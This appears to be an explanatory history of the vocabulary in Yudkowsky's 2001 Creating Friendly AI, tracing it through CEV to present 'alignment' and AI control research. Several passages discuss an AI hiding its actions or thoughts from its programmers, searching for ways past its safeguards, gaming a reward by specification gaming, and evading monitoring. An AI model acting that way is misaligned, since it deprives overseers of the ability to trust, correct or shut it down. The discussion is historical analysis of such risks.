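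Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. A mind whose supergoal is to destroy itself won't try to survive, and one whose goal stays achieved forever no longer needs to exist once it has succeeded. More importantly, he denied that convergent subgoals were "a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal isn't stronger in any particular mind just because many possible minds would share it. A Friendly AI would weigh more computing power against everything else it cared about. People who write about AI risk today tend to stress that an AI with the wrong goals would have these subgoals and nothing to weigh against them. Yudkowsky accepted this too, and gave it as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly.

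The scenario's original name now appears mainly as a historical entry. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, alexvermeer's entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, repeats the 2001 definition and the attribution to Minsky.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported the proof two days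 later. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge published no version for human readers because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

So an AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without a solar system's worth of hardware. This tells us little about Minsky's scenario, which never depended on how hard the problem was. The scenario requires an AI that wants the answer above all else, sees even a small benefit in more computing power (a little more certainty that the proof is right, say) and is able to take it. Claude's situation was very different. Torres relays a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated work under an expert's guidance. According to the summary of Alpöge's own account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search on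 easier ground, then moved it to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. So Claude was working on the problem because a person had asked it to, and Yudkowsky expected no catastrophe in that case. The subtitle of Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the question of whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof may well be a warning about what AI can do, but Minsky's scenario was about an AI's goals.

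### Wishes and specifications

In the "Devil's Contract Problem", an AI follows the letter of an order but not its spirit, like the devils and djinns of older stories. Yudkowsky called the problem "diabolic" when the servant resents its orders and twists them, and "golemic" when it doesn't understand them, like the golem in Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay* that digs a ditch ten miles long. He pictured a wish as a region in the space of possible interpretations. Interpretations that respect the spirit of the wish cluster near the center, and those that satisfy only the wording lie around the edge. A diabolic servant deliberately chooses an interpretation at the edge, while a golemic one chooses at random.

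In his entry, Yudkowsky complained that people raise this problem "far too often given its relative severity and probability". An AI would have no evolved resentment to act on. On misunderstanding, he pointed out that people who decide to cross a street don't pave it over or spend the rest of their lives crossing it, so minds can evidently interpret their own wishes sensibly. He wanted designers to stop drafting careful wishes with endless subclauses and to build an AI that would arrive at the same wishes by itself.

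The nearest current term is "specification gaming". In a well-known example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and the AI learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. Neither Yudkowsky's devil nor his golem fits this very well, because the AI had no grudge and was given only a score, not an instruction it could misread. Yudkowsky also mentioned a possibility that fits better, an AI that ends up with some unforeseen tendency unlike any human one. He gave it one sentence and credited it to "some of the better speculations".

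In a 2007 post, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky gave the problem far more weight. He imagined a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her out, and it blows up the building and throws her clear. The machine has no mind, so it is neither malicious nor stupid. Yudkowsky argued that extra clauses wouldn't help, because a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares the wisher's whole standard of judgment. The 2001 entry and the 2007 post both advise against trying to fix the wording, and they differ mostly in emphasis. The entry used the ease of crossing a street to show that the problem could be avoided, while the post stressed how much a machine would need to have in common with people to avoid it.

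### Ethical injunctions

An "ethical injunction" is a rule with no exceptions, meant for situations where a seemingly sound argument for breaking it is more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky wrote that in humans, such rules compensate for an evolved tendency to overrate oneself. This bias is why people who conclude that the end justifies the means have mostly been wrong. An AI wouldn't have the bias, but a young one might know too little to judge such arguments.

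His main example for AI was "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an AI makes 10,000 decisions. In one, hiding something from its programmers really would be best, and the AI recognizes this. In ten others, it reaches the same conclusion by mistake. Then 10 of its 11 arguments for concealment are wrong, even if the AI finds all 11 equally convincing. Yudkowsky added that acting on the wrong ones would do far more damage than acting on the right one would do good, so the AI should decide in advance to ignore them all.

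The rule shouldn't last forever, because Yudkowsky could think of circumstances in which he would want an AI far more intelligent than humans to hide something from him. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably gone wrong, much like a person who thinks they are too altruistic to be corrupted by power. He suggested an exception for an AI with transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe because an AI wouldn't be tempted to overestimate its own intelligence just because the rule was inconvenient.

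He also admitted that an AI that no longer wanted to be Friendly would probably ignore the injunction. The injunction is mainly useful earlier, when an AI that is still Friendly and understands the reasoning can help its programmers build safeguards against its own future failure. One of these safeguards was a readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept on storage the AI couldn't alter, which would record any plan to hide something before the AI could carry it out.

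The phrase, apparently Yudkowsky's coinage, is uncommon now, but he kept the argument. In a 2008 post, "Ethical Injunctions", he wrote that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it seems right, because the reasoning is much more likely to be mistaken than right. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave, includes a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Claude is supposed to follow them even when it can't immediately answer an argument for breaking one.

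The resemblance is close, though it doesn't show that Anthropic got the idea from CFAI. CFAI is about an AI's own errors. Claude also talks to huge numbers of people, some of whom try to argue it into something terrible, so a rule that doesn't bend to clever arguments also protects against manipulation. Yudkowsky was also warier of absolute rules. He wrote that calling a rule unconditional makes it psychologically stronger for a human, but for an AI it only makes the rule less sensitive to context, "and not one bit stronger".

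### Working with the AI or against it

"Adversarial attitude" is Yudkowsky's name for expecting an AI to behave like a hostile human, and so trying to cripple or enslave it. He thought this attitude was self-defeating. Programmers who force one unwanted feature on an AI need inhibitions to protect the feature, then more inhibitions to protect those, until every gain in the AI's intelligence becomes a threat. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp". An AI that can rewrite itself can remove any of its code that it disagrees with. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source would work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream", because such an AI would treat both only as evidence of what a programmer wanted.

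The opposite is "unity of will", in which the programmers and the AI reach the same decisions because they share goals and knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the chief obstacle was a habit of speech. When John Doe says that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. People automatically replace the speaker's name with their own, and they expect an AI to do so too. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without this habit could think about itself in the third person. It would recommend safeguards for another new and untested AI, so it should also recommend them for itself, even ones that slow it down a little, provided they would slow an unFriendly AI much more.

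This gives an AI that is already Friendly a good reason to accept safeguards. It doesn't help with an AI that only appears to be Friendly, and of that case Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Many safety researchers now disagree, at least for AIs that aren't yet superintelligent. Research on "AI control" designs monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. By the glossary's standards, this research takes the adversarial attitude. The researchers argue that it would be reckless to rely on a model's goals when nobody can yet verify them. Their work deals with the period in which some restraints can still hold an AI, whereas CFAI assumes that none can.

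Yudkowsky didn't give up the idea. Under his later "non-adversarial principle", designers should never build an AI that looks for ways to harm them and then rely on blocking it. An AI that searches for a way past its safeguards is a failed design, even if the safeguards hold. The principle still allows safeguards as a second line of defense, in case the designers have made a mistake. This is very close to his 2001 advice to programmers to be "a professional paranoid instead of an adversarial paranoid".

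## Which terms were abandoned, and why?

Yudkowsky gave up most of CFAI's vocabulary within three years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he restated his 2001 problem as how to give an AI a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) that people could correct, in a design that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. In 2001 he had understood the math but hadn't learned the usual terminology. "I made up silly names of my own," he wrote, blaming his youth.

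This explains only some of the changes. CFAI's supergoals do roughly the job of a utility function, and "desirability" is close to what decision theorists call expected utility, so those terms had standard replacements. "Shaper", "anchor" and "causal validity semantics" named parts of Yudkowsky's design, and they disappeared because he stopped proposing it. None of them appears in the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self hadn't got the theory right, "not even close", though he could see the foundations of the new theory in the old one. He also credited the old vocabulary with making a solution much easier to find, because it gave him a language for describing solutions.

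On his homepage, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. He tells readers to treat it as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." The notice covers CFAI, which dates from June 2001, but it is too broad to be good evidence that he abandoned any particular term, especially as he kept several of CFAI's ideas.

Yudkowsky's autobiographical posts from 2008 are more specific, and they mostly criticize his plans. In 2001 he thought a superintelligence might discover an objective morality by itself, and Friendly AI was partly a contingency plan in case there was none. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realized what they would have done. He had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI, but that hadn't been enough to make him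 stop. He had wanted to be able to say he was ready to start coding, and he hadn't believed, on a gut level, that the future could be lost.

CFAI shows a lot of confidence that Friendliness can be achieved. Yudkowsky predicted that even a hurried project would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. He wrote that people should be able to look back afterward and say "that we never came close to losing". By 2004 he thought the hard part of Friendly AI was finding a framework for its goals that didn't automatically wipe out humanity.

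### From Friendliness to coherent extrapolated volition

CFAI had a starting account of Friendliness, based on doing what people asked, and a final one, based on traits that nearly all humans share. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) replaced both.

Yudkowsky introduced the term "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and thinks it is in box A, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

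CEV applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Yudkowsky coined more terms here, calling unpredictability in the result "spread", self-contradiction "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to people as they are now "distance".

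Agreement depended on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

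Yudkowsky demoted these weighting rules two days after writing them, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt. He left them in the paper to show that he was still working things out, and warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

In CFAI (2001), Yudkowsky compared humanity's combined altruistic preferences to a laser. He reused the comparison in 2004, writing that hatreds between Israelis and Palestinians cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, reinforce one another.

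"Renormalize" also survived, with a narrower meaning. In CFAI it meant that the whole system evaluates its own parts and history. In the 2004 paper it means that the process for extrapolating people's wishes can rewrite or replace itself if those people would want that. Philosophers already used the term "reflective equilibrium" for something similar, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until the two fit together.

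Yudkowsky later set CEV aside as a near-term plan. In a 2022 post, "AGI Ruin", he wrote that CEV was far too complex for a first attempt at advanced AI.

### The Sysop and the Transition Guide

A "Sysop", short for system operator, is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent, within certain citizenship rules. Nobody could have another person killed, take more than their share of resources or upload someone against their will. He imagined offering each of the six billion people then alive a six-billionth of the Solar System. They could do anything they liked with their share, but trying to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house, for example, would produce an "illegal operation" error.

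Yudkowsky arrived at the Sysop by asking what would go wrong without one. If every new superintelligence founded a separate society, or "polis", with its own rules, most might be good, but he argued that sooner or later one would be an aggressor and seize everything not behind impregnable defenses. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. But impregnable defenses would also let the ruler of a "hell polis" torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could intervene.

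The "Transition Guide" was the Friendly AI that would take humanity through the change. It would become superintelligent, develop nanotechnology or whatever else it needed, find out what the new situation was like, and decide whether there should be a Sysop. Even in 2001, Yudkowsky insisted that this last decision wasn't the programmers' to make. He forecast that a Friendly AI would choose a Sysop, but he never made it part of the specification.

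The 2004 paper uses neither term. It gives the Transition Guide's role to an "initial dynamic", the process that works out what humanity would want. Humanity's extrapolated volition could then replace this process with another AI, a legislature, a constitution or something else.

The citizenship rules had no such successor, because Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the principle behind them. He wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, after the operating system feature that stops one program from interfering with another's memory. He had ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. One reason was that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that served only each individual's own extrapolated wishes might turn babies into "super-infants" instead. He also thought that giving individuals absolute rights couldn't be undone,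 because they would have no way to rewrite the rules between them, while a collective process could still decide to hand everything over to individuals.

To see why he shouldn't write his own morality into the AI, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity instead, and he thought he should follow the same advice.

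As a result, CEV could permit exactly what he had wanted the Sysop to prevent. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent beings. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The remaining protection was an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He recognized that the judge might reject a good outcome, since someone from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000, and a good future would probably contain things that horrify people today.

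### The Law of Pragmatism

According to the glossary's "Law of Pragmatism", any form of thinking that people can formalize mathematically, or implement in a provably correct way, is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. Yudkowsky allowed "very, very few" exceptions, including Bayes' theorem. The law fit the AI he had in mind, which would have many interconnected parts and tolerate errors. It also fit his low opinion of classical AI programs, where a symbol labeled "hamburger" contains no real knowledge of hamburgers.

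By 2004, Yudkowsky was writing that the technical side of Friendly AI "requires, like, actual math and stuff", and he wanted an AI to keep its goal intact through self-modification with a probability close to 100%. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If an AI rewrites itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal each time, it has about a 63% chance of corrupting the goal at some point. He and his colleagues later spent years on formal logic, including how an AI could prove that a successor was trustworthy. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was a major obstacle.

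Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have retracted the law by name. He didn't strictly have to, because the law is about what makes a mind intelligent, while his later demand was about what keeps its goals stable. But someone who believed the law would have had little hope of proving much about an intelligent AI.

### Safeguards and pronouns

CFAI's "wisdom tournament" was a test in which the AI would simulate itself with handicaps such as less intelligence, false information, built-in biases and an instinct to kill. If the handicapped versions still made Friendly decisions, the unhandicapped AI would have a large margin of safety. "Controlled ascent" was meant to stop self-improvement from outrunning supervision. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI stops improving itself after 50,000 unsupervised improvements, and saves its state and shuts down at 51,000. If it is still running at 51,050, a separate piece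 of code shuts it down. A "flight recorder" would keep every input and keystroke in memory that nobody could overwrite, so that the programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any moment.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have argued against these safeguards later. They probably went out of use along with the seed AI they were designed for, since counting improvements makes most sense for a program that edits its own code in small steps. The 2004 paper has a simpler precaution, which is that a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down if humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. Developers today also test their models under adverse conditions and keep logs of what they do, but that is ordinary engineering practice and doesn't necessarily come from CFAI.

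Yudkowsky also abandoned the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis". He had used them because "he" and "she" implied human mental machinery and "it" made long sentences ambiguous. By 2004 he was using "it" and "itself". He had also become uncomfortable with calling the system an AI, and said that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, a name that leaves little need for a personal pronoun.

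"Singularity" lasted longer. The glossary defines it as the creation, through technology, of intelligence greater than human. Confusion led the institute to drop the word from its name in 2013. The word's meaning also changed. On his homepage, which still has a section called "Singularity", Yudkowsky writes that the term is obsolete and "no longer means what it did".

### Critics

CFAI opens with praise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the guidelines that the institute released with CFAI. He objected that only a superintelligence could work out what "Friendliness" meant, which left no rigorous standard for the AI's values until one did. He also thought the institute had neglected politics.

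CEV didn't really answer the first objection, because it too leaves the AI to work out what people would want. Yudkowsky instead attacked Hibbard's own proposal to build machines that recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and value it above all else. The 2004 paper warns that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces, and he later named Hibbard's proposal as an example of the mistake. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do, so it wouldn't confuse a molecular smiley face with a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that the training examples might fit both categories equally well, in which case the AI couldn't learn from them which one its makers had in mind.

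On politics, Yudkowsky eventually went much further than Hibbard had asked. In CFAI he opposed regulation because he thought a committee would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible. In 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems.

By 2008 some of Yudkowsky's readers had lost patience with the term "Friendly AI". In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Tim Tyler complained that there were hundreds of posts about it and none seemed to explain what it meant, and he asked to whom such an AI would be friendly. Another commenter thought a formal definition was a reasonable minimum requirement for taking him seriously.

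Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, had a more practical objection. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky replied that the problems of Friendly AI were problems of building AI, with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. This was another change from 2001, when he had covered goals and intelligence in separate documents and expected the work on goals to be a small addition. His reply didn't answer Legg's point about the race. Yudkowsky thought researchers had to put the race out of their minds to see the problem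 clearly.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The institute kept the name "Friendly AI" for more than a decade. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI". The language changed about a year later. In November 2014, Stuart Russell wrote on the website Edge that researchers should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The following month, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI released a research agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

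Russell seems to have supplied the word "alignment", and MIRI widened its use. An article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped found, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the task of giving an AI human preferences. The article uses "AI alignment" for the whole field, including problems such as getting an AI to accept correction.

"Aligned" had some clear advantages over "Friendly." "Friendly" suggests a pleasant manner, and Yudkowsky needed a capital letter and several glossary entries to make it mean anything else. "Friendly" also builds in an answer to what the AI should want, while "aligned" leaves that open, so people who disagree about values can use the same word.

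This openness probably helped the word spread, but it also let its meaning drift. A company can call a chatbot aligned if it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about AIs that could kill everyone. By 2022 he was complaining that the broader use had diluted the term, and he began calling his own concern "AI notkilleveryoneism".

That name stayed a half-joke, and "alignment" is still the standard term in 2026. The leading AI companies use it for their research, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it themselves in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Friendly AI" now appears mainly in writing about the history of the field.
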